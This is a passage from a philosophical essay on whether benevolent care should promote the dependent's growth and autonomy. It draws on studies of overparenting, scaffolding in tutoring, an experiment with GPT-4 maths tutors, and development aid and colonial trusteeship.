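Real parents don't know N, the number of years their child will spend alone, but teaching can be worthwhile even if they aren't sure of leaving. Suppose the daughter has a one in five chance of spending 40 years alone, and will otherwise spend none. Her expected number of years alone is 8, which is just enough to make teaching worthwhile. This argument doesn't work on the guardian, because he has lined up a successor and another after that. His ward will never be alone, so N is 0 for her too.

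People's intuitions about care seem to depend on the future in a similar way. In *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) modelled a carer who predicts how a learner will plan and tries to change the learner's beliefs in useful ways. They also asked participants to judge between improving the learner's knowledge and completing a task efficiently. Participants favoured knowledge, as the model predicted, but only when it would be valuable later.

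Someone who thinks the guardian should teach anyway has to add something to the score. Suppose that running her own affairs is worth an extra 0.3 a year to the daughter, because directing her own life is good for her. After ten years of lessons, each year in which she manages for herself scores 1.2, compared with 1 if her father does everything. She makes up the 5 points in 25 years, even if he remains available to help throughout. But the extra 0.3 is premise 2 written as a number, and nothing else in the model supports it. If the carer might never leave, as a superintelligence might not, the case for growth depends on that extra value or something like it.

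### Why parents take over

Parents often do more for their children than this reasoning supports. In *When Bayesians take over* (2025), Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled a parent who watches a child struggle with a task and repeatedly decides whether to wait or take over. Waiting takes time and causes frustration. But success is worth more when the child achieves it alone, because the child also learns and gains a sense of accomplishment. The parent doesn't know how skilled the child is, so she starts with a guess and lowers it after every failure.

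Their equations reduce to a simple rule. The parent should wait as long as

p × (value of the child's success − value of a takeover) ≥ cost of another attempt,

where p is her current estimate of the chance that the next attempt will work. Say that a child is trying to open a box. Opening it himself is worth 10, having his mother open it is worth 6, and each attempt costs 1. She should wait while p is at least a quarter. If her estimate starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3, 1/4 and then 1/5 as he fails, she takes over after the third failure. If she comes to think that he would learn more from opening it, and values his success at 12, she waits until the fifth.

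The researchers compared this model with the behavior of 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. The children had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear, which took 11 steps. Half the parents, chosen at random, read a note saying that putting on clothes builds skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence. The other parents read that it would help their child get more out of the museum. Parents took over more on harder steps, and less when they had read the note about learning or thought their child was skilled.

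Parents were randomly assigned which note to read, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the note changed what parents did. The finding about skill is weaker because parents rated their child's skill after the task, and fastening every strap themselves may have lowered their opinion of the child's ability.

The main report of the experiments, *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues, 2025), also includes a survey of 77 American parents. The parents said they took over less on tasks they saw as better chances to learn, which were mostly academic. In two experiments with 140 participants, the researchers then presented getting dressed as a chance to learn. Parents took over less whether the researchers called it a big or small opportunity.

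These results make it harder to infer a lack of benevolence from unnecessary help. If a short note can make a mother step back, she was probably helping her son because she hadn't thought of putting on shin guards as educational, not because she loves to be needed. That supports premise 4's allowance that a carer can be mistaken about the dependent's good. The experiments measured only what parents did in one session, so they don't show that the children were better off afterwards. The 60 parents at the museum also had a median income of $175,000, so their results may not apply to poorer families.

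Income may affect how much parents let their children do for themselves. Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe data from over 400 American parents, who often misjudged what their preschool children could do and how much the children would gain from trying. Parents with lower incomes took over tasks more, and the researchers are studying whether these parents have a different view of the drawbacks of letting a child try. A father who will lose a shift if he misses the bus has good reason to tie his daughter's shoes himself, even if he knows what she would learn from doing it.

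### What surveys of families find

Most of the evidence on whether growth is good for children comes from surveys. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. It used self-determination theory, which holds that people have a basic need for autonomy. A parent supports autonomy by considering the child's point of view, offering choices suited to the child's age, giving reasons for rules and letting the child express herself. Psychological control means steering a child through guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love.

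Autonomy support had a correlation of 0.30 with children's well-being (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.33) across the 46 studies that measured both. Differences in autonomy support therefore account statistically for about 9 per cent of the differences in well-being. Psychological control had a correlation of 0.26 with ill-being, such as depression and anxiety, across 171 studies.

Parents who support autonomy also tend to use less psychological control, such as threats and guilt, and that alone could explain why their children do well. The researchers tested this by including both kinds of parenting in one model, and autonomy support still had a link of 0.26 with well-being. Removing threats and guilt may therefore not be enough, although a statistical adjustment can't prove it.

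Overparenting is closer to what the guardian does. Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, cite a definition of overparenting as developmentally inappropriate parenting marked by overinvolvement in a son's or daughter's life and decisions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring*, analysed 44 studies and found small correlations between overparenting and offspring's depression (0.20) and anxiety (0.16). The peer-reviewed version, *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health*, reports the same figures and finds no sign of publication bias for depression. Most participants were young adults, often students, so the results provide little evidence about parents who tie a five-year-old's shoes.

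*Intrusive Parenting and Adolescent Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms* (Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues, 2026) used a broader category that includes psychological control, overprotection, helicopter parenting and a lack of autonomy support. Across 231 studies of people aged 13 to 25, intrusive parenting correlated at 0.24 with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, and at 0.22 with externalizing symptoms, such as aggression. Psychological control was more strongly linked to internalizing symptoms than helicopter parenting was. A mother who makes her son feel guilty for going out may therefore be more worrying than one who fills in his university forms.

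All of these figures are correlations, and at least three explanations for them don't require overparenting to harm children. An anxious boy may cause his parents to hover. Anxious parents may hover and also pass on a tendency to anxiety. A depressed daughter may describe her parents more harshly than her sister would. About 76 per cent of the studies in Bradshaw and colleagues' analysis, and 83 per cent in Hu and colleagues', were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time and can't show whether the overparenting or the child's problems came first.

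The findings may depend on who reports on the parenting. When trained observers, teachers or other outsiders did so, Bradshaw and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant link between psychological control and ill-being. Ryan and colleagues found larger associations when only the child reported. Results also varied widely between studies, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as the child's age.

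A cautious reader can still take the surveys as modest support for premise 2. Children whose parents support their autonomy tend to do somewhat better, and the parenting probably explains at least part of that. But "autonomy support" in these studies isn't the same as preparing a child to leave. A father who sets a firm bedtime and explains why can score well even if his daughter needs him as much as ever. So the surveys are better evidence for the value of directing one's own life than for the value of managing without help.

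Overparenting also counts against treating autonomy-promoting care as a necessary condition of benevolence. Hu and colleagues say that it typically stems from parental concern and love. If so, many parents want their children's good for the children's own sake and still hinder their growth.

### Childhood may be good in itself

Schapiro calls childhood a predicament, and Kleiman-Weiner's objective measures only what happens after it. In "Unfinished Adults and Defective Children" (2015), the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues instead that childhood has value of its own and isn't just preparation for adult life. Children have some valuable abilities to a greater degree than adults, and there is something good about having no settled self yet and being able to experiment with who to be. A girl who dies at ten may have had a good life, even though she never reached adulthood.

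This is a serious problem for a carer who counts only the later period. Suppose that relentless drilling would reduce the score for the daughter's ten years at home to 0 but raise her skill from 0.9 to 0.91. If only her years on her own matter, her father should drill her. If both periods count, drilling loses 5 points compared with teaching and gains a hundredth of a point for each year she lives on her own, so she would need more than 500 such years for the gain to exceed the loss. Counting both periods therefore answers much of the objection, and a benevolent parent has good reason to do so, since the child at home and the adult who leaves are the same person.

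The goods of childhood also conflict with growth less often than the example suggests. A boy who spends a summer building dams in a stream is enjoying his childhood while learning about water, arguing with his friends and deciding what to do next. A parent who keeps him dependent to preserve his childhood can't make it last, and leaves him less prepared for adulthood.

But part of the objection still holds. A good childhood is carefree partly because somebody else is worrying about the rent. A seven-year-old who had to help manage the family's debts might grow up faster and be worse off for it. Her dependence is part of what is good about being seven, not just a drawback that her parents should reduce as quickly as possible. The argument must be consistent with a benevolent parent promoting growth at a pace that leaves room for this dependence.

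### Families that value interdependence

Lewis wanted parental love to work toward a time when the child no longer needs it. In many families, however, a grown daughter who needed nobody would look like a failure. Her parents hope that she will live nearby, ask their advice, and look after them when they are old. If benevolence requires parents to want their children's independence, most parents in such families would seem to lack it, which is absurd.

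The Turkish psychologist Cigdem Kagitcibasi gives the best reply in "Autonomy and Relatedness in Cultural Context" (2005), where she argues that psychologists had confused autonomy with separateness. Autonomy is the degree to which a person governs herself, while separateness is her distance from other people. A woman who lives with her parents in Istanbul and gives them part of her wages, but chose her own career and husband, is autonomous without being separate. A young man who takes whatever job his father picks doesn't become autonomous by moving to another city.

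Kagitcibasi also explains why parents in some places have reason to prefer obedience. When a family lives off the land and has no pension, an independent son may leave his parents without support in old age. As families move to cities and become richer, parents depend less on their children's money but still want to be close to them, so they can allow more autonomy without losing that closeness. A parent's demand for obedience may therefore come from a lack of other security, and it is poor evidence about whether the parent loves the child.

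If she is right, the objection defeats the demand for independence but not the demand for autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues agree that a person can rely on others autonomously, as when a teenager willingly takes guidance from parents whose judgement she trusts. They found that neither a country's individualism nor its respect for hierarchy significantly affected the link between autonomy support and well-being. That is encouraging, but nearly half of their studies came from North America, and they found too few from Africa, Oceania or South America to test those regions.

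The evidence on overparenting is less consistent. Hu and colleagues cite research in East Asia that linked higher parental involvement, even when the offspring saw it as overparenting, to fewer depressive symptoms and greater life satisfaction. They suggest that families there may see it as support rather than intrusion. In their preprint, they name culture as one reason studies disagree, but in the published analysis they found that only developmental stage made a significant difference to the link between overparenting and depression. Ryan and colleagues also found no significant difference between regions. The same behavior, such as a daily phone call from a parent, may still help people in some cultures and annoy them in others, and averages across whole regions may be too coarse to show this.

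None of this excuses parents who want obedience for its own sake. A daughter who lets her parents choose her husband may be directing her own life, if she knows she could refuse and trusts them to choose well. If they have brought her up so that refusing never occurs to her, she is in the same position as the ward, however close the family is.

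## Teachers and pupils

A teacher has done her job when her pupils no longer need her. Lewis, a university teacher himself, thought this made teaching dangerous for people who love to be needed. In *The Four Loves* he says a good teacher works toward the day when his pupils are fit to be his critics and rivals. He also describes a Dr Quartz, who gave his pupils a great deal of time and attention until they began to defend views of their own, and after that was always too busy to see them.

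Pupils eventually leave their teachers, so there is always a time when they will be on their own to prepare them for. This is difficult because a teacher has to give help that makes her help unnecessary, and some philosophers have doubted that anyone can do this.

### Lending help and taking it back

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how a tutor taught 30 children aged three to five to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The paper uses the word "scaffolding" for help that lets a child finish a task she couldn't manage alone. Builders take scaffolding down once the wall can stand, and a tutor should likewise withdraw help once the child can manage without it.

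The pyramid described in Wood's (1986) *Aspects of teaching and learning* has five square layers of four blocks each, every layer smaller than the one below, and a single block on top. To make a layer, the child joins two blocks by a peg and a hole, so that two half-pegs form a whole one. She joins the other two so that two half-holes form a whole one, and then fits the pairs together. Any peg fits any hole, so children can make plenty of mistakes, and four-year-olds can't build the pyramid without teaching.

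The tutor let the children work out as much as they could. She started with words and used her hands only if words failed, although showing worked better than telling at every age. Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, a set of student notes, reports that the five-year-olds made more than 75 per cent of their correct assemblies unassisted, the four-year-olds 50 per cent and the three-year-olds 10 per cent.

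The exact rule for giving more or less help came from other studies with the same blocks, including one of mothers teaching their four-year-olds. Wood sorted the mothers' instructions by how much each one controlled the child's next move.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts in general terms | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Says what to do or look for | "Get four big blocks" |
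| 3 | Shows which blocks | Points to them |
| 4 | Prepares the blocks | Turns a pair so that the hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins two pairs while the child watches |

The tutor should immediately give more help if the child fails, and less help in the next instruction if the child succeeds. Wood found that the more often a mother followed these rules, the more her child could do alone afterwards.

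Suppose a four-year-old called Mia has the blocks in front of her. The tutor says, "Now you make something" (level 1), and Mia balances a large block on a small one. This fails, so the tutor tells her to get four big blocks (level 2). Mia collects two big ones and two small ones. The tutor points to the big ones she missed (level 3), and Mia picks them up. Because Mia succeeded, the tutor must now help less, and only asks her to fit two of the blocks together (level 2). Mia presses two flat sides against each other. The tutor points to a peg and a hole (level 3), but Mia can't line them up, so the tutor turns the blocks to face each other (level 4) and Mia pushes them together. For the second pair, the tutor only points. For the next layer she only says which blocks to look for, and for the one after that "your turn" is enough. When Mia starts the fourth layer without looking up, the tutor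 says nothing.

This gradual withdrawal is called fading, and it is hard even for a tutor who knows the rule. *The Why?*, a keynote address from 2002 (Wood, 2021), describes how strongly people want to step in when they see someone struggle with something they can do themselves. Wood thinks that holding back all day is one reason teachers of young children go home exhausted. The parents in the hockey-gear experiment gave in to the same urge.

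### Does the rule work?

The rule has failed its best test. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* describes how Nienke Smit and her colleagues at Utrecht University repeated a 1978 experiment in which Wood and two colleagues compared the rule with three other ways of teaching children to build the pyramid. The original experiment had 32 children, eight for each method, and the repeat had 285. Smit's team published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Children whose tutor followed the rule did no better than children whose tutor only demonstrated, only talked, or alternated between very little help and a great deal.

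The 1978 result was always suspicious because it put the rule's advantage at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The eight children who had the rule in 1978 also made far more attempts than those in the replication, so they may just have been unusually eager.

Smit's result is evidence against applying the rule as a formula. It doesn't show that tutors should keep helping forever, because the experiment compared four ways of teaching a child to build the pyramid and didn't test continuing to build it for her.

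The evidence on fading is mixed. Brian Belland and colleagues (2017) combined 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Pupils who had scaffolding scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on average, but the benefit was about the same whether or not the software changed its help along the way. Research on the expertise reversal effect is more favourable to fading. Beginners learn more with detailed guidance, but people who already know the subject often learn less with it than when left to work on their own. A meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across many experiments. These findings could both hold if most pupils are still beginners when a short course ends, and so have little to gain from fading during it.

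A teacher has good reason to withdraw help from a pupil who has learned the subject, but no formula for when to do it. Wood says he once thought the timing was straightforward but no longer does. A teacher who helps for a month too long has probably just misjudged the pupil.

A benevolent teacher, like the ward's guardian, sometimes has to offer help that nobody has requested. Wood and his wife Heather used a computer tutor that helped only when a child asked, but research on help-seeking suggests that children who know least are also less likely to ask when they are in trouble, and less able to use the help they get.

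### The paradox of education

In a passage that Ellerman quotes, the German philosopher Leonard Nelson takes the aim of education to be a person who judges and acts by his own insight and doesn't let outside influences determine what he does. Since a teacher is an outside influence, Nelson asks how anyone can influence a person from outside so that he will not let himself be influenced from outside. He says that we must either solve this problem or give up educating people.

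The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle also argued that a teacher can't "dragoon his pupil into thinking for himself", or conscript him into volunteering. Yet a pupil has learned almost nothing until he can, of his own accord, go beyond what the teacher gave him.

Ryle answers that the teacher can't do this, and that we only thought she had to because we picture teaching as putting facts into a pupil for him to repeat. The standard reply, which Ellerman traces from Socrates through Augustine to Dewey, is that help with thinking has to be indirect. A teacher can set a good problem, ask a question or remove a distraction, but the pupil has to do the thinking. Ellerman borrows an example from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, in which a father has ten minutes to teach his child English words. He can explain a few words or show her how to use a dictionary. If he shows her the dictionary, she knows no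 new words after the ten minutes, but his time no longer limits how many she can learn.

This solves the logical puzzle, which Nelson made look harder than it is by changing his terms halfway through. He begins with someone whose behavior outside influences don't *determine*, and ends by asking for someone whom they don't *affect*, which describes nobody. A juror who changes her mind after a convincing witness testifies is responding to an outside influence, but she is still judging for herself, because she would have ignored a bad witness. In the same way, a girl who has learned long division from her teacher can find a mistake in the teacher's own sums.

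The reply is less successful as advice on how to respect a pupil. In Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), the tutor hardly ever gives orders. He arranges the boy's surroundings, and even stages incidents, so that the boy seems to discover everything for himself. Rousseau advises the tutor to let his pupil always believe that he is the master, while the tutor really is. This help is indirect, but it leaves the boy less free than a lecture would, because he could argue with a lecture. Ellerman says that a helper should put fuel in the tank without taking over the steering wheel. But a helper can follow that advice and still control what a pupil does by arranging his surroundings, as Rousseau's tutor does.

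Emile has no way to find out what his tutor is doing and object to it. A teacher can avoid this problem by explaining her methods as soon as pupils can follow the explanation, and by teaching them to check what she tells them. Some of the standards they use to check her will have come from her. This is unavoidable, since everyone gets their first standards from somebody, and it does little harm if pupils can later judge her by those standards. Dr Quartz taught his pupils to judge their teacher very well, but then couldn't bear it when they judged him.

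### Rancière's objection

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière rejects even the Socratic version of this. *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987) tells the story of Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher who spoke no Flemish and in 1818 had Flemish-speaking students at Louvain who knew no French. Through an interpreter, he told them to learn the French text of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* using a facing translation. He explained nothing to them and expected very little when he later asked them to write in French about what they had read, but they wrote well.

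Rancière concludes that explaining is less necessary than teachers suppose, and that it also does harm. When a teacher explains a book, the pupil learns what is in it, but he also learns that he couldn't have understood it without her, so he will need another explanation for the next book. The teacher promises that he will be her equal one day, but he never is, because she always stays one explanation ahead. In Rancière's view, the pupil can learn without an explainer, but the explainer needs him to be incapable. He thinks Socrates made pupils dependent more thoroughly than anyone, because Socrates led a slave boy to a truth of geometry by asking questions whose answers he already knew, and so showed the boy that he couldn't get there by himself.

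Rancière therefore wants the teacher to treat equality as a starting point instead of a goal. He means equality of intelligence, not of knowledge. He doesn't claim to have proved that everyone is equally intelligent, but proposes to assume it and see what people can do. The teacher still insists that the student pay attention and asks what he sees, what he thinks of it and how he knows, but she leaves him to understand the material himself. An illiterate father could teach his son to read in this way.

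If Rancière is right, a person who gives autonomy-promoting care may be patronising the dependent even while helping her grow. The tutor who points Mia to the right block has already decided what she is trying to build and how far behind she is.

Defenders of expert instruction reply that beginners need explanations. In "Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work" (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argue that a person can hold only a few new items in mind at once. An expert gets round this limit by drawing on thousands of familiar patterns stored in memory, but a beginner who has to search for a solution uses up the attention he needs to learn it. David Klahr and Milena Nigam (2004) tested this with eight- to ten-year-olds who had to design fair experiments with balls and ramps. About three quarters of the children mastered the method after a teacher explained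 it with examples, compared with about a quarter of those who explored by themselves. Those who discovered it alone did no better on a later task than the children who had learned it from the teacher.

Jacotot's students also had more help than the story suggests. They were literate adults who could look up the meaning of every sentence in the translation, while a six-year-old with a page of algebra has no comparable help.

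These replies defeat the advice to stop explaining, but they don't answer Rancière's complaint about a promise of equality that nobody keeps. The guardian could tell his ward every year that she isn't quite ready for her own bank account, and he might believe it. A teacher can guard against this by regularly letting pupils show what they can do without her, and by accepting what they show. She can also assume that they are as intelligent as she is and still explain fractions to them, as a doctor might explain a scan to a doctor from another field.

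### An AI tutor that gives answers

The clearest recent test of help that pupils later lose took place at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the experiment, in which nearly a thousand pupils received different kinds of help with mathematics. The AI tutors ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

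*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints and not the answer. The table shows the average scores out of 100, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and other differences.

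| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Anyone who judged the tutors by how well pupils did while using them would have rated both highly.

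GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might have harmed pupils by misleading them. But pupils did not do clearly worse on exam questions when GPT Base tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers think it more likely that pupils used the tool as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" They had some reason to ask, because practice scores counted toward their grades.

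GPT Base gave pupils what they wanted, and those who used it didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Pupils who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Pupils' opinions of either tool, like the ward's contentment, were poor evidence that it was good for them.

Later evidence partly supports this. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, warns that general-purpose chatbots can weaken memory and critical thinking if nothing in their design makes pupils do the work. In experiments released in April 2026, people who had used AI for only about ten minutes then did worse without it and gave up more readily. But *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged pupils manage their own learning when its rules stopped it from giving answers.

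But an unrestricted chatbot doesn't always do harm. In another experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without ordinary AI tools. Those who could use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and were still ahead a week later. Far more of them had asked the AI to explain difficult ideas than to write their essays. When students wrote essays without AI a week later, those who had used it for explanations improved more, while those who had let it write for them lost their gains in quality. What pupils ask for may matter as much as what the tool allows, and a fifteen-year-old who wants to finish his exercises will ask for something different from a student who is curious about the topic.

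It is hard to say how far the Turkish result applies to newer systems. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old. A model that makes fewer mistakes will mislead pupils less often, but it is also a more dependable substitute for their own work.

Bastani and colleagues didn't test fading either. Pupils had the tutor throughout practice and lost it all at once in the exam. GPT Tutor followed half of Wood's advice by holding back the answer, but it had no instruction to give less help as a pupil improved, which a human tutor would have done after seeing a pupil get four problems right in a row.

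## Development aid and trusteeship

Aid agencies usually describe their work as temporary. Ellerman notes that the World Bank and Oxfam both claim to help people help themselves, as President Truman did when he launched American aid to poor countries in 1949. Colonial governments made a similar claim about whole peoples. A child grows up whatever her parents intend, and a school course has a fixed end, but nothing comparable makes an aid agency or a colonial governor leave. Much more therefore depends on the carer's decision about when to stop.

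### Help that gets in the way

Ellerman (2007), in *Helping self-help*, calls the party that offers assistance the helper and the party that receives it the doer. A doer can be a farmer, a village council or a government, and the name is a reminder that the recipient should be the one acting. This raises the same puzzle as Nelson's about education. It's hard to see how the doers are helping themselves if the help really matters, or what the helper is for if they are.

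Ellerman thinks most help fails in one of two ways. The first is by overriding the will of the people being helped, as when a lender promises a ministry a loan if it sells the water company by March. The lender has supplied both the plan and the motive, and the ministry signs to get the loan although nobody there believes in the sale. Ellerman cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who predicted that such doubts would lead to half-hearted implementation or sabotage once the money had arrived. Ellerman compares these helpers to people in a helicopter above a maze, who can see the way out and push those inside toward it with rewards and penalties. The helpers may be right about the route, but the people inside don't learn to find it themselves.

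Help can also undercut the doer's will. Ellerman doesn't oppose short-term disaster relief, but he worries that relief which continues for years on the sole condition of need rewards people for staying in need. Insurers call this problem moral hazard, where people with full cover take fewer precautions. He finds it even in the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after 1948. Robert Marjolin, a French official closely involved in the plan, wrote in 1952 that the constant possibility of American aid was "destructive of willpower". Ellerman thinks the aid wound down because the Korean War made other demands and there was no permanent bureaucracy to keep it going.

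Most aid now has a permanent bureaucracy. Doctors, social workers and aid officials make their living from other people's needs, so helping people to help themselves means working to eliminate their own jobs. This gives them a financial reason to keep people dependent, which adds to Lewis's worry about carers who need to be needed.

Ellerman concludes that good help has to be indirect. He imagines giving his daughter 100 dollars when the bus fare to visit her aunt and uncle is 50. If she can spend the money on anything and still buys the ticket, she already wanted to go, and the gift only made it possible. If he gives her the money on condition that she visits, he has supplied a motive as well as the means. Aid should resemble the unconditional gift and help pay for a change that people already want.

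Funding projects that villagers already want works only once. When people hear that somebody is paying, they start designing projects to attract the money, and the helper can no longer tell which ones they would have wanted anyway. Ellerman therefore suggests keeping money in the background. He admires the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which gave labour and civil rights groups a place to plan and learn from each other, but no funds. Where an agency does pay, it can ask the people it helps to match its contribution or to finance the first stage themselves.

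A drawback of that last proposal is that a village that can't afford the first stage may want the well as much as its richer neighbour does. Ellerman concedes that direct delivery can work for vaccines, but calls this a very special case. I think the exception is rather large, since a child who dies of measles will never direct her own life. In *Autonomy and/Or Economic Development?*, a sympathetic review of an earlier book by Ellerman, Krimerman (2008) objects that some gifts, and even some impositions, can gradually make people more self-reliant, a claim that a trial can test.

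### Who decides what counts as growth

A helper who avoids both mistakes Ellerman describes may still have the wrong idea of what the doers should become. The American philosopher Denis Goulet spent his career on this problem. He lived among nomads in the Sahara and worked in French and Spanish factories. According to Gasper (2011), in *Denis Goulet*, he became the leading English-language proponent of development ethics, the study of what counts as a good change in a society, who should pay for it and who should decide.

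Goulet (1996), in *A New Discipline*, says that poor nations want self-reliance, by which he means making the basic decisions about the speed and direction of change themselves. He distinguishes this autonomy from self-sufficiency or independence, since a self-reliant country can still import its rice and hire foreign engineers. He also distinguishes having more from being more, and counts a society as developed only when its people can be more. Amartya Sen later popularized a related idea, defining development as the growth of people's real freedoms.

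In an interview with Gismondi, *New Ethics Of Development* (1990), Goulet described two very poor Quechua communities in Bolivia that set up co-operatives to sell traditional weaving and pottery because their young people were leaving for the city. Only 40 or 50 of the roughly 200 families in each community joined, but the co-operative divided its first profit into 200 shares, one for every family. It also turned down a battery-powered kiln, because only one or two people would have known how to run it and they would have become a privileged group. The villagers understood what the kiln offered but cared more about avoiding that inequality, a choice a visiting engineer would probably have called backward.

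An outsider who defers to a community usually defers to whoever speaks for it. In this example "the community" decided, but three quarters of the families had stayed out of the co-operative at first, and some of the young people may have preferred the city. Goulet's method also takes a great deal of time and skill, as Gasper mentions. An agency that works in 4,000 villages can't send someone with Goulet's training to live in each one.

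Goulet defined underdevelopment as vulnerability, a lack of control over the forces that affect you, and held that people who take no part in a decision have no power over its results. In *El subdesarrollo como vulnerabilidad*, Camacho (2011) points out that this can't mean everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A student has no vote on her exam grade. A slave owner can't demand a say in whether his slaves are freed on the grounds that he will lose by it, and a tyrant's opposition has no bearing on his subjects' right to be free. Camacho's exception matters when the carer is a government deciding whether to give up a territory.

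### Does aid make people dependent?

If gifts weaken people's will to help themselves, a family that receives a cow, an allowance and a visiting adviser should lose its gains when the support stops. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, tested such a package in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed the programme and called it "Graduation". In most places, villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, field staff checked the poorest households, and the researchers then randomly offered the programme to about half of the eligible households. The sample had 10,495 households.

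Each household in the programme chose an asset from a list, usually livestock or goods for petty trade, worth between $437 and $1,228 after adjusting for local prices. It also got training, home visits over two years, and food or cash for a few months so that it wouldn't have to sell or eat its livestock. Households usually got a savings account and some health education or care as well. The average cost equalled 100 per cent of a household's consumption before the programme.

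When the programme ended, the households that received it did significantly better than the others on all ten of the study's main outcomes. A year later they were still ahead on eight, and the gains in consumption, household assets and food security had hardly shrunk. Their income was higher in every country, and their consumption was higher everywhere except Honduras, where many families had chosen chickens that then died of disease. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs in five of the six countries.

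These results are awkward for the stronger version of Ellerman's theory. In *Helping people help themselves* (2001), a World Bank paper, Ellerman argues that doers can't receive help as a benevolent gift, because that increases dependency. He also attacks the idea of a "big push" out of poverty, which is how Banerjee and colleagues describe the programme. Outsiders chose the families, drew up the list of assets and sent advisers to check that people looked after the assets, yet the families went on to earn more by their own work, as one would expect from Krimerman's objection.

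Ellerman could approve of some features of the programme, since each family picked its own asset and the support ended after two years. The trial compared the whole package with nothing, so it can't show which parts mattered, and it didn't test support that never ends. Only the gains in physical health and women's empowerment faded. The women's empowerment index was the closest the study came to measuring autonomy, so the evidence that families became better at supporting themselves is stronger than the evidence that women gained more control over their lives.

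The longest follow-up comes from the Indian site. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, found that consumption was still 0.6 standard deviations higher after ten years, and income 0.3 higher. The effects grew for seven years and then held. One main reason was that families took better-paid jobs, often by migrating. The programme had aimed to make them self-employed in their own villages, so many of them used the help in ways the helpers hadn't planned, which is a better sign of autonomy than larger herds of livestock would have been.

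Results elsewhere were weaker. Nathan Barker and colleagues (2024) went back to the Ethiopian households after seven years and found that the effects had faded. *Impact of a livelihood promotion program on income generation and food consumption* (2022), a study from Bangladesh, cites critics who accept that the gains are real but doubt they are large and lasting enough to lift families out of poverty.

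Trials of cash transfers test more directly whether aid makes people dependent. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken (2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. In a Kenyan trial by Banerjee and other colleagues (2023), some villages were promised a monthly payment for twelve years and others the same payment for two. After about two years, people in the twelve-year villages were working as much as people in villages without payments, but had moved from wage labour into businesses of their own. Their businesses had also grown more than those in the two-year villages, probably because a guaranteed income makes risks safer to take.

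*Tackling psychosocial and capital constraints to alleviate poverty* (2022) adds a case from Niger, where very poor women already received regular cash from the state. Researchers gave some of them savings groups, coaching and business training, together with a cash grant, psychosocial support or both. All three combinations improved the women's economic position, so regular relief had evidently not destroyed their interest in earning.

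The evidence is more mixed in rich countries. In an American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The effect was real but small, and recipients may have spent some of those hours on things they had good reason to prefer, such as looking after a child.

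So the claim that aid makes poor households idle is mostly false. None of these trials tested Ellerman's criticism of aid to governments, so they don't refute it. A widow with three goats has no reason to tell a donor she wants a fourth if she doesn't, but a finance ministry that depends on loans may have its best staff spend their time writing what lenders want to read.

### Guardians of whole peoples

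An aid agency can make its help conditional but usually can't imprison people who refuse it, as colonial governments could. Some of the most capable defenders of colonial rule justified this power by the growth it was supposed to produce in the people subjected to it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may coerce a competent adult for his own good, but he exempted children and what he called backward societies, whose people as a whole he considered still under age. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" provided that it aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it. It had to end once they could improve through persuasion and free discussion.

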